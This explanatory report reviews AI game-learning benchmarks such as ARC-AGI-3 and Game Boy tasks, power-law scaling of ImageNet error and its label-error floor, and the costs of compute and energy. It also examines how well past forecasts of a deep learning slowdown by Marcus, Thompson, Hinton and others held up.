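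### Learning new rules quickly

Large language models work out the rules of a new game from a running record of play, without changing their weights. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared this with human learning on 12 simple grid games, in which players had to discover what each coloured object did and how to win. The 32 human participants saw the games on a screen, but the models received a text list of colours and positions, so they did not have to recognise objects in an image.

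People solved 75% of the levels they attempted. The best of eight openly available reasoning models, DeepSeek V3.2, solved 65%, while a descendant of DQN solved 28% after far more practice. Most of the language models needed about as many moves as people to win a level for the first time. But later wins on a level took the models a median of 45 to 88 moves, compared with 32 for people, partly because some models repeated their entire first winning route, including the detours.

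The models played under different conditions from the adults, with a limit on moves instead of 60 seconds per level and general hints about grid games in their instructions. They had also already learned from vast amounts of text, as the adults had from years of ordinary experience. "Fast learning" here means needing little practice in the new game, whereas DQN started with random weights. But the difference in the amount of practice needed is so large that it probably reflects a real change in how AI learns games.

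Models did much worse when they had to play from images. *AI GameStore* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, February 2026) used a language model to build simplified versions of 100 popular phone and computer games, which people then tested and corrected. Each of 106 people played ten games, with two minutes per game. Seven multimodal models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, played from screenshots. The game paused after every second of play while the model chose its next actions.

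The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This is a geometric mean, which gives failures a lot of weight. A model that scored 1%, the lowest value allowed, on 35 games and 27% on the other 65 would have a geometric mean of about 8.5% but an ordinary average of 18%. The actual results were split in a similar way, with all the models getting almost nowhere on 30% to 40% of the games and scoring well below the human median on most of the others.

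Slow reactions explain little of this, since the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games. They had the most trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out hidden rules. Ying and colleagues also rated vision, but it was not one of the three weakest skills.

### The jump on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests how models learn unfamiliar puzzle games with no instructions. Players must find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games are turn-based. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that each action returns a text version of the frame. A high score therefore shows skill at exploring and planning more than at seeing.

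The first scores were 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The later scores below come from ARC Prize's official list, *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Official score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
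| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

Part of the September jump comes from a change in how the model connects to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored at most 62.7% with the Standard harness, the software ARC Prize uses to compare all models on equal terms. With this harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which preserves its hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize began reporting both figures with this model, so the earlier scores presumably come from the Standard harness. If so, the like-for-like rise since July was from 7.8% to 62.7%, an eightfold increase in under two months.

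Memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting, even with extended reasoning turned off. With the Standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%. The Provider Adapter scores are a reasonable measure of what the model can do in use, because the adapter supplies no rules or solutions, and people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The Standard scores also depend on how well the model takes notes.

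The gap has not closed since. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter and 70.3% with the Standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 led on the Standard harness with 81.2%.

The result also reverses the old objection about practice. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions taken by those who completed each level. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison is fairly strict because it excludes people who never finished. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way.

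The 99.9% run cost nearly $19,000, while ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted. Cheaper systems are catching up. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built on an open model that scored 75.56 on the test's public competition leaderboard, using a single graphics processor for nine hours without internet access. Competition scores are not directly comparable with the official ones, but they show that the skill is not limited to the largest models.

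### Games made for people

Commercial games are messier than the ones ARC Prize designed for its test, which have fixed rules and clear endings. In September 2026, *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues) tested models on 500 short tasks in ten Game Boy titles, such as unlocking a door or blowing up an enemy with a bomb. The models saw the screen and pressed one button at a time. The best, Gemini 3.6 Flash, completed 49.3% of the tasks. Its common failures included misjudging positions on the screen and pressing a button at the wrong moment.

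Ashok and colleagues also tried to let an openly available model improve by exploring the games without guidance. When the model practised tasks it had set for itself, its success rate fell from 40.7% to 22.6%, probably because it often misjudged whether it had succeeded. When it instead wrote itself a guide based on unusual moments of play, the rate rose only from 40.7% to 41.5%, with gains on some games and losses on others.

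A further trial compared official Pokémon games, which have many walkthroughs online, with two little-known versions made by fans. In Pokémon Red, Gemini 3.6 Flash planned from the first frame to trigger a scene it could only have known about in advance. It soon obtained its first Pokémon, won a battle and reached the next city. In the fan-made Pokémon Brown, where the player has to walk to a neighbouring town to get the first Pokémon, the same agent wandered around the starting town and never left it. Much of its success in Red evidently came from prior knowledge of the game.

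Ashok and colleagues note that models had already scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, and attribute this to its simpler games. GPT-6 Astra achieved that score with the Provider Adapter, but they did not test that model. They tested three low-cost commercial models and two openly available ones with about 30 billion weights. Claude Haiku 5.5, a newer version of one of the low-cost models, scored only 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3 in October. The contrast between 49% and 99.9% may therefore be due as much to the models as to the games.

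There is also evidence against their claim that even leading models can't finish a complex game like Pokémon without special software that reads the game's memory. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months before GPT-6 Astra, beat Pokémon FireRed from the screen alone. But FireRed is a remake of Pokémon Red, so the model could have drawn on the same walkthroughs. Its success shows that a strong model can see and act well enough to finish a long commercial game, but not that it could finish one it had never read about.

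## Why does each further cut in error cost more?

Each further cut in error takes more computing because a network's error tends to follow a power law, in which multiplying the computing by a fixed factor always multiplies the error by a fixed factor. If ten times as much computing halves the number of mistakes, halving it again takes another tenfold increase, or a hundred times the original amount. Go programs behaved similarly, gaining a roughly constant number of Elo points from each doubling of hardware.

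Researchers disagree about how much more computing each cut in error takes. A regression on ImageNet models published up to 2020 implies that halving the error takes about 500 times as much computing, while controlled experiments with one type of network imply about 34 times as much. Errors that no amount of computing can remove may explain much of the difference between these estimates. Better algorithms have also halved the computing needed for a given accuracy every 9 to 16 months.

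### A power law with a floor

Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Vision Transformers*, describe ImageNet error with this formula:

error = a × compute^(−b) + c

Compute is the amount of arithmetic spent on training. The other symbols are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs:

- *a* sets the level of the curve. It is the removable error at one unit of compute, and a better algorithm can lower it.
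- *b* sets how steeply error falls. If *b* is 0.3, ten times the compute halves the removable error. If *b* is 0.11, ten times the compute removes only 22% of it.
- *c* is the floor, the error that would remain even with unlimited compute.

Wrong labels and pictures with several valid labels both add to *c*. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) treats *c* as a property of the dataset. *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) attributes it partly to the learning method. If so, a new method could lower it. On ImageNet, label errors alone could put *c* near 12% for a model that never reproduced the wrong labels.

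When some error can't be removed by adding compute, total error can seem to stall near that floor even while the removable error keeps shrinking at a steady rate. In the invented example below, every tenfold increase in compute halves the removable error, and the floor is 8%.

| Compute | Removable error | Measured error | Share of measured error removed by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
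| 1 | 32% | 40% | – |
| 10 | 16% | 24% | 40% |
| 100 | 8% | 16% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 12% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 9% | 10% |

The first tenfold increase lowers the measured error by 16 points and the last by only one, although the same law applies throughout. Log error also understates the progress.

Ignoring the floor also exaggerates the compute needed for further progress. Someone who fitted a power law without *c* to the first and last rows would conclude that halving the error takes about 210 times the compute, when halving the error above the floor takes only 10 times. Fitting only the last two rows would give a figure of nearly 4 million times. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) describes the same distortion in a simplified reconstruction problem, where the fitted exponent is smaller for total error than for error above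 the floor.

Zhai's team found signs of an error floor in real results. They trained vision transformers with 5 million to 2 billion weights on up to 3 billion images. On logarithmic scales, the lowest error at each level of compute followed a straight line over a more than hundredfold range of compute. The largest models then began to do worse than the line predicted. The smallest models did better than it predicted, because even a program that does almost no computing gets a few answers right by guessing.

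The floor depends heavily on the test. The team's largest network, ViT-G, beat the older BiT-L by 2.9 points on ImageNet's official labels. Its lead was only 0.3 points on ReaL, the 2020 relabelling that accepts several valid answers, but almost 12 points on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in odd positions. The larger network was clearly better at recognising objects, but ImageNet scores had little room left to rise.

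### Returns to more data and larger networks

The most direct way to measure the slope is to train similar networks on different amounts of data. Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu did this in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained ResNets on growing portions of ImageNet, from 1 to 800 images per class, and looked for the best network size for each portion.

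With fewer than about 25 images per class, the networks did little better than guessing. Beyond that point, top-1 error fell in proportion to the number of images raised to the power −0.309, so halving that error took about 9.4 times as many images. Top-5 error fell faster, with an exponent of −0.488, so halving it took about four times as many.

Speech gave a similar result. The team trained two recognisers with different designs on up to 11,940 hours of recordings. For both, the share of wrong characters fell with an exponent of about −0.3, so each halving took roughly ten times as much speech. In all the areas they tested, a better design lowered the error curve but did not make it steeper. A new design could therefore give a one-off gain, but the next halving would still require the same multiple of data as before.

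Reaching a target error rate takes less additional data in perception than in language modeling. *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy* (2019) extended curves of error against training data to target error rates chosen partly on experts' advice. Speech recognition would need 33 times more data to reach its target, while language models that predict one character at a time would need 971 times more.

Hestness and colleagues measured data, not compute, but their figures allow a rough conversion. The best network size for ImageNet grew in proportion to the number of images raised to the power 0.573. Halving top-1 error takes 9.4 times as many images, so the best network has about 3.6 times as many weights. If training compute is proportional to images times weights, halving top-1 error takes about 34 times the compute, and halving top-5 error about nine times. These figures apply only well above the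 error floor, which none of the team's realistic tests had reached.

More data helps only if the network is large enough to learn from it. Zhai and colleagues tested this by giving each pre-trained network ten labelled pictures per ImageNet class. For a network with 5.5 million weights, increasing the pre-training set from 30 million to 3 billion images raised accuracy only from 51.6% to 52.1%. The same increase raised the accuracy of a network with 303 million weights from 72.2% to 81.5%. The larger network also needed more data to benefit from longer training. When it trained ten times longer on the same 30 million images, its accuracy fell from 72.2% to 67.2%.

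This helps explain why AlexNet gained so little from extra data in 2012, since the network had barely grown.

### The ninth-power estimate

Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, estimated how much computing power progress had required in practice. They searched 1,058 papers on image classification, object detection and three language tasks for error rates and computing requirements. The hardware used for training had clearly grown. Noisy Student, the leading ImageNet model of 2019, trained for about as long as AlexNet, but on about 1,000 TPUs instead of two graphics cards.

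They first gave a theoretical reason to expect costs to rise at least as fast as the fourth power of performance, where performance means 1 divided by the error. The argument has two steps:

1. Deep networks work well when they have more weights than training examples, so the number of weights has to grow with the data. The cost of training is proportional to weights times examples, and therefore grows with the square of the number of examples.
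2. According to statistical theory, a typical estimation error falls at best in proportion to 1 divided by the square root of the number of examples. Halving the error therefore takes four times as many.

Four times the examples and four times the weights require 16 times the compute, which is 2 to the fourth power.

For image classification, the fourth power is a rule of thumb rather than a strict minimum. The theory is about the size of numerical errors, while ImageNet error is measured by counting wrong answers, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not always equivalent. In the Baidu experiments, the best network size also grew more slowly than the data. The rough conversion above gives about the fifth power for top-1 error but only about the third for top-5.

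The published models appeared to need much more computation. Thompson and colleagues plotted the logarithm of ImageNet error against the logarithm of computation for 51 models and fitted a straight line with a slope of −0.11. This slope implies that computation grows with about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 13.9 for the exponent. Differences in computation explain 43% of the variance in the logarithm of the models' error.

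Halving the error therefore takes about 512 (2^9) times as much computing. The table shows how much that figure changes with the fitted power.

| Estimate | Power | Computing needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu experiments, top-1 error (rough conversion) | about 5 | about 34 times |
| Thompson and colleagues, low end of interval | 7 | 128 times |
| Thompson and colleagues, main estimate | 9 | 512 times |
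| Thompson and colleagues, best models only | 11 | about 2,000 times |
| Thompson and colleagues, high end of interval | 13.9 | about 15,000 times |
| Thompson and colleagues, training hardware | about 14 | about 16,000 times |

The main estimate counts the operations in a single pass through the network. Training compute also depends on how many images the network sees during training and how often it sees them. Only the last row, which is based on 13 models, uses a direct measure of training compute. That measure is the number of processors multiplied by their speed and running time.

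### Objections to the regression

Published models don't always reach the lowest error possible with their compute. Some researchers design networks to run on phones and others try out an idea without tuning it, so a line through all their results describes typical practice rather than the best possible. Zhai's group and the 2025 study of language-vision models avoided this problem by using only the lowest error at each level of compute.

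Thompson and colleagues partly answer the objection with a second fit, aimed at the best 10% of models for any given amount of computation. That fit gave an exponent of 11, so wasteful models don't account for the steepness. But even the best published models seldom come from a systematic search for the model that needs the least computation, so the minimum computation needed could still rise less steeply as error falls.

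The team found 166 ImageNet models, but the papers gave enough detail to get computation figures for only 62 and training hardware for 43. Where a paper gave only the size of a network, the team estimated the number of operations from that. Random errors in these estimates flatten the fitted line and make the exponent look higher than it is. The hardware figures are a partial check because they come from different details in the papers. They also suggest that computation rises steeply as error falls, but the two exponents, 9 and 14, are far apart.

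The estimates for other tasks are harder to believe. For object detection on COCO, the fitted power was around 50, which would mean halving the error takes about a quadrillion times as much computing. It is more likely that a plain power law is the wrong formula for COCO, where some of the missing score may come from disagreements over where a box should go. Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker (2025), in *Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI*, plotted COCO and ADE20k scores against model size and found that both level off. They take this as evidence of diminishing returns to scale, but scores would also level off if the test itself had an error floor.

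These projections are also unstable. In 2020 Thompson and colleagues calculated that reaching 5% error on ImageNet would take about 100,000 times more computing. A later version of the analysis, covering 1,527 papers, lowered the estimate to 567 times, according to Varoquaux and colleagues. Improvements in the best models between the two versions may explain part of the difference, but a range this wide is a poor basis for forecasts such as the team's for 2025.

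The missing error floor is the most serious problem, and neither the fit to the best models nor the hardware figures account for it. Suppose the true law is a fifth power, as the Baidu experiments suggest, with a floor of 8%. Lowering the error from 40% to 11.5%, about the range from AlexNet to Noisy Student, would then take about 60,000 times the compute. A plain power law drawn through those two points would have an exponent very close to 9. The real floor is uncertain, and this calculation leaves out improvements in algorithms, but it shows that the two estimates could describe the same law and that the ninth power may largely result from ImageNet's labels.

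### How much better algorithms save

These figures assume that methods stay fixed. Thompson and colleagues also added the year to their regression, as a proxy for better algorithms, and found that three years of progress had about the same effect as ten times the computing. At that rate, better algorithms would cut the computing needed by a factor of 512 in about eight years. Adding the year did not change the estimated dependence on computing, and it raised the share of variance explained from 43% to 55%.

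In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations needed to train networks designed between 2012 and 2019 to AlexNet's top-5 accuracy of 79.1%. The best network of 2019, EfficientNet-b0, needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet. It took half as many operations per image and one twenty-second as many passes through the training set. The computing required had halved about every 16 months. Under the original Moore's law, in which chips double in power every two years, hardware would have become only 11 times as efficient over the same period.

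The 44-fold figure depends partly on details of training. AlexNet had nearly reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if its creators had stopped there, the figure would have been 30-fold. Changing the newer networks' training schedule often altered their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Hernandez and Brown nevertheless believe their method understates progress, because it leaves out AlexNet's own advance over older methods, which might have needed vastly more computing to reach the same accuracy.

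Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted one equation to 124 published ImageNet models without retraining any of them. The equation treats accuracy as the product of two factors, one limited by compute and the other by the number of training images, and allows both to improve each year.

For AlexNet, the equation's two factors are about 0.71 for compute and 0.86 for data. Their product is 61%, close to AlexNet's actual top-1 accuracy of 59.3%. With unlimited compute but the same images and the methods of 2012, accuracy would have stopped at 86%. A shortage of data therefore also acts like a floor on error, although more images or better methods could lower it.

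According to this model, better algorithms halved the compute requirement about every nine months. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 25 months, and includes the 16 months that Hernandez and Brown found. The table converts each estimate into the time needed for a 512-fold saving in compute, which is nine halvings.

| Estimate | Method | Halving time | Time to save a factor of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
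| Hernandez and Brown | retraining networks to AlexNet's accuracy | 16 months | 12 years |
| Thompson and colleagues | yearly trend across 51 models | about 11 months | 8 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | equation fitted to 124 models | 9 months (4 to 25) | 7 years (3 to 19) |

Much of the disagreement is about which target to choose. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that an easy target such as AlexNet's accuracy hides progress, because early networks could also reach it with a little more compute. A hard target makes progress look larger, since an early network might never reach it with any amount of compute. In their own model, the halving time falls from 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy to less than one month for a target of 88%. Hernandez and Brown had the same concern and ran a smaller check at the level of ResNet-50, a much more accurate network from 2015. The halving time was 17 months,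 almost the same as at AlexNet's level. This is some evidence against a strong effect of the target, though neither level was near the best accuracy of 2019.

Thompson and colleagues point out that savings in compute at an accuracy researchers reached long ago may not carry over to accuracies nobody has reached yet, so the table doesn't guarantee that error will halve every decade without extra compute. Some new methods also help only at a large scale. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment in which a miniature vision transformer performed badly when given no more compute than a convolutional network from 1989.

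Algorithms also seem to have contributed a smaller share of later gains. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the shares by changing the year, the compute and the data one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the effect of each change. Better algorithms accounted for 65% of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50, and extra compute for the rest. From ResNet-50 to ViT-e, a large vision transformer, algorithms accounted for 34%, compute for 41% and data for 25%. Later gains therefore relied more on spending, which is easier to cut back. These estimates don't show that algorithmic progress slowed, because their equation assumes a constant pace and the data were too sparse to test that assumption.

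### Spreading the cost over many tasks

Another objection is that the cost of halving ImageNet error is the wrong measure, because the same pre-trained network can serve many purposes. Most leading models since 2019 first learned from other, much larger collections of images. ViT-G then reached 84.9% accuracy with only ten labelled pictures per class, under 1% of ImageNet's training set. If a developer spends 512 times as much on pre-training but uses the network for 500 tasks, the cost per task is about the same. Zhai and colleagues make a similar point about the energy used in their own experiments.

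Sharing a model across tasks makes a large training cost easier to justify, but each further halving of error still multiplies that cost by the same factor. The developer also has to pay for the whole training run before any task can benefit. To keep the cost per task constant, the number of useful tasks would have to grow as fast as the total cost.

Sharing a trained network does not reduce the computation needed to run it, and a larger network does more arithmetic for every picture it classifies. Running a network can use more energy than training it. Google reported that running models took 60% of the energy it used for machine learning from 2019 to 2021.

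### The energy cost of accuracy

Yang and Armour (2025), in *The Hidden Joules*, measured the energy used to run 1,200 ImageNet models, the largest comparison of its kind. A preprint, *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2024), gives the details. The team ran every available pre-trained model from the timm library on two types of Nvidia graphics processor and read the chips' power sensors 100 times a second. They tried different batch sizes for each model, because processing one image at a time leaves a modern chip partly idle and would have made the larger networks look more efficient relative to the smaller ones.

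Energy use per image varied by a factor of about 10,000. The table follows the most accurate models as energy use rises.

| Energy per image | Top accuracy | Error | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | about 40% | 60% | – |
| 10 times as much | about 80% | 20% | 67% |
| 100 times as much | about 87% | 13% | 35% |
| 1,000 times as much | about 90% | 10% | 23% |
| 10,000 times as much | hardly higher | about 10% | almost none |

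Returns diminished even when measured by the share of errors removed, so accuracy nearing 100% doesn't fully explain the pattern. A floor on error could explain part of it. If the floor is 8%, as in the earlier illustration, the second and third tenfold increases each removed about 60% of the error above it. At that rate, the fourth should have added about another point of accuracy. It added almost nothing, so the largest models in the library were probably also inefficient for this task.

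Yang and colleagues extended their curve to 100% accuracy and got 207 megawatt-hours of electricity to classify a single image. This figure has little practical meaning, because a model with a perfect score on ImageNet would have to reproduce every wrong label.

Energy use also depends on the software and the input size, as well as the network's accuracy. Running the same models with TensorRT, Nvidia's optimised software, cut energy use to about a quarter on average. In models that accept several input sizes, energy use rose almost in proportion to the size of the picture, while accuracy barely changed.

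Newer models improved the trade-off between accuracy and computation unevenly. Each year, researchers produced more accurate models at the high-computation end of the range and, less regularly, more efficient ones at the low-computation end. Progress was slower in the middle, where a user would look for high accuracy with moderate computation.

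## What did forecasters infer from the slowdown, and were they right?

Several forecasters tried to predict where deep learning would stop, because test scores were flattening and each reduction in error took more resources than the last. Those who said that the leading perception tests had reached diminishing returns were mostly right. Those who also predicted little progress in language, common sense or unfamiliar problems were mostly wrong, and some were proved wrong within two years. Optimists wrongly expected that good scores on images would quickly lead to machines that could do a whole job.

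Much of the disagreement is about whether AI as a whole will level off the way individual tests do. The evidence since 2017 favours the view that as progress slows on one task, it picks up on another, but it doesn't show how long that can continue.

### Language and the trend of 2017

In her 2017 survey on the blog srconstantin, which included the withdrawn claim about ImageNet, Constantin also wrote that deep learning for language "doesn't generally seem to do better than trendline". Programs without deep learning had improved steadily on analogy questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, until they matched the average applicant. A method from matrix algebra held the record for recognising paraphrases. In translation, Google's new neural system had no clear lead on BLEU, but human judges rated its translations 60% to 87% better. BLEU is an automatic score based on the words and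 phrases a translation shares with a reference translation.

Her description fitted the data of the time. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected published results on thousands of tests and found only modest gains in language until 2018. Large gains then clustered in 2018 and 2019, so the slow trend ended within two years of the survey. The human ratings of Google's translations had already suggested that the automatic scores were missing an improvement.

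Constantin also speculated that deep learning might suit images and sound better than symbols. That guess was wrong, since language models became the field's most general systems. She concluded more broadly that no evidence showed deep learning to be "headed for general AI in the near future". This was a fair description of the evidence in January 2017, because each network of the time did one job, but it was a poor forecast of the next decade.

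She also thought "far-superhuman abilities" were more likely in games than elsewhere, and AlphaGo Zero confirmed this later that year. She wrote that machines were "still far away from human accuracy" on speech. This was true for distant microphones and overlapping voices, but Microsoft had announced the year before that its system matched commercial transcribers on telephone calls.

### The wall of 2018

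The psychologist Gary Marcus began *Deep Learning* (2018), a critique of the field, with a December 2017 remark by François Chollet, a Google engineer known for the programming library Keras. Chollet wrote that in vision and speech "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". He was right about the main tests. The rate of improvement in the ImageNet contest had roughly halved after 2015, even when measured in log error, and gains on the Switchboard telephone calls were small after 2017. But much of the slowdown was specific to these tests, since face search in video and the recognition of oddly posed objects kept improving quickly.

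Marcus concluded more broadly that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten limits, several of them specific enough to check.

One limit was common sense. In *Deep Learning* he asked whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, and whether a pin stuck into a carrot makes a hole in the carrot or in the pin. He wrote that "deep learning has little to offer such problems", and that as far as he knew nobody had tried using it on them. Current language models answer such questions easily. Another limit was learning from a definition. A person told that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21 can say at once whether they have one, but he wrote that deep learning "lacks a mechanism for learning abstractions through explicit, verbal definition". Language models today can use a new word after reading one sentence about it, with no change to their weights.

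He was also sceptical about games. An Atari agent that had learned to play Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle slightly or put a wall in the middle of the screen, so it had evidently not learned what a paddle or a wall was. That was a fair conclusion about those agents. By November 2026 models were completing the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, though they used software that preserved their reasoning between moves.

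His warning about altered images has held up best. He noted in 2018 that four years of work had produced "no robust solution", and even the best-defended classifiers still misclassify many of these images.

The theory behind the list explains why some items aged badly. In 1997 Marcus had trained small networks to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers. The networks copied unseen even numbers but failed on odd ones, returning 14 for 15, for example. Every even number ends in 0 in binary, so no training example ended in 1. Marcus inferred that networks fill in gaps between their training examples but can't go beyond them, and that deep learning had no general solution to this.

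Later systems reduced the problem partly by training on far more varied data, so fewer questions fell outside the range of the examples. CLIP's success with odd poses came almost entirely from the diversity of its training images. Marcus had assumed that training data would stay narrow compared with the open-ended problems he had in mind. He also feared that disappointment could cause a collapse in AI funding like the one in the 1970s. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, estimated that around half a trillion dollars had since been invested in scaling up AI.

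### The wall of 2022

Marcus returned to the subject in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022). By then the argument was about language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which had become steadily better at predicting text with more data and computing. He wrote that "we may already be running into scaling limits in deep learning". He argued that predicting the next word was different from understanding, and that the steady trend, like Moore's law, was an observation that might stop holding. His evidence included DeepMind research in which larger models improved less on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense than on other measures.

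Marcus added that deep learning struggled "even in domains as orderly as arithmetic". In a 2021 contest to play NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, a program built on hand-written rules had beaten the best deep learning entry by three to one. He recommended hybrid systems that combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the explicit rule-following of ordinary software.

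Reasoning and mathematics then became two of the fastest-improving areas. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which AI overtook human experts. In late 2023, experts scored 65% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39%. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.7% in December 2024. The forecast was wrong to claim that the limits had "already" arrived in March 2022.

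Marcus defends a narrower reading of his essay. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he conceded in 2025 that "I wrote the essay too soon", but said that events had borne out its claim that adding data and computing would not be enough. In an interview with Communications of the ACM, he said the essay was about why scaling would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a May post, Marcus (2026) called its substance "100% correct", citing the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which runs code and relies on conventional software around the model.

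He had already argued for hybrids in the original essay. Tools also matter a great deal. Running code, for example, more than halved a Qwen model's mistakes on the BabyVision puzzles. But the essay's definition of symbol manipulation covers almost all software, and he had already counted AlphaGo as a hybrid because of its search program. By that definition, a language model with a calculator would confirm the forecast.

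Results from the International Mathematical Olympiad give a stricter test. In 2024 Google DeepMind entered AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, which worked in formal languages. They needed experts to translate the problems and days of computing to score 28 points out of 42. A year later Gemini Deep Think, which had less explicit symbolic machinery, scored 35 while working in ordinary language and within the time limit for human contestants. Neither result shows the effect of scaling alone, because developers were improving their training methods as well as enlarging their models.

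### A forecast of 5% error by 2025

In *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns*, Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2021) extrapolated the gains since 2012 and found that the best ImageNet error might reach 5% by 2025. Using the ninth-power estimate of computing requirements, they estimated that training such a system would take about 10^28 operations, cost $100 billion and emit as much carbon dioxide as New York City does in a month.

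Nobody built a model with 5% top-1 error, and the best error stayed near 9%. The 5% target was also a bad one, because if 12% of the official labels are wrong, a model could reach it only by repeating more than half of the wrong labels.

Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to follow the curve far enough to spend $100 billion or produce a month's worth of New York's emissions, though these figures are often quoted as predictions. They wrote that researchers would instead either find more efficient methods or give up on these problems, in which case "progress will languish". Something like both happened on ImageNet. The computing needed for a given accuracy kept falling, but the best scores stopped rising and researchers turned to other tests.

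Their practical warning has held up less well. They cited the $4 million cost of training GPT-3 as an early sign that computing costs were becoming a constraint, and mentioned that OpenAI had left a known mistake in the model because retraining was too expensive. Companies have since spent far more, partly because a general model can earn money from many tasks at once.

The team doubted this solution. They concluded from earlier networks' poor results on ObjectNet that a general-purpose system might need an enormous amount of data. CLIP, released earlier in 2021, did need hundreds of millions of images, but it already handled unusual poses well, so the promise they called "far from being realized" was closer than they thought.

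### Forecasts that expected too much

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who built AlexNet with his students, told a conference in Toronto that hospitals should "stop training radiologists now". He said it was "just completely obvious within five years deep learning is going to do better". Marcus wrote in Nautilus that no radiologist had lost a job to AI by the spring of 2022.

Hinton drew a conclusion about employment from a claim about accuracy, but reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work. According to Marcus, the systems of 2022 made little use of a patient's written history and sometimes misread dirt on an image that a person would have recognised as dirt. A hospital that followed Hinton's advice in 2016 would have been short of radiologists in 2021, regardless of how the networks scored on a test set.

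In the same year, Andrew Ng, another prominent researcher, suggested a more general rule, which Marcus quotes: if a typical person can do a mental task in under a second, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. Eight years later, leading multimodal models still often misjudged whether two circles overlapped, although simple classifiers trained for that task could tell. Ng's rule worked better for systems trained on examples of a particular task than for general systems.

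Some optimistic forecasts came true. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written that computers would soon "read legal documents" and "give medical advice". Marcus replied in 2022, "Maybe, but maybe not". Chatbots now do both. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which an AI system correctly diagnosed at least 80% of 304 difficult published cases, compared with 20% for a group of physicians. The developer ran the study, and the physicians were generalists who could not look anything up or consult colleagues, so the comparison overstates the gap.

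*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is easier to score because it contains many measurable predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on the quantities they had predicted was about 65% as fast as expected. An update with data up to July 2026 raised this to about 75%. In the scenario, AI advances from automating programming to superintelligence within 2027. At 65% of the predicted pace, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

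### The scaling debate of November 2024

Developers first pre-train a language model, teaching it to predict enormous amounts of text. Later stages include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program rewards good answers. Until 2024, most discussion of scaling concerned pre-training.

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's three creators and a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. The Obsolete Newsletter's *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall* credits Marcus with the phrase "hitting a wall" and notes that he had argued in April that language models were reaching diminishing returns.

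Later evidence partly supports the narrow claim about pre-training. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) judged that GPT-5, released in August 2025, was probably not built on a much better pre-trained model. That was some indirect evidence that OpenAI saw weaker returns from pre-training than from reinforcement learning, though a company may also hold back a larger model for other reasons, such as the cost of running it.

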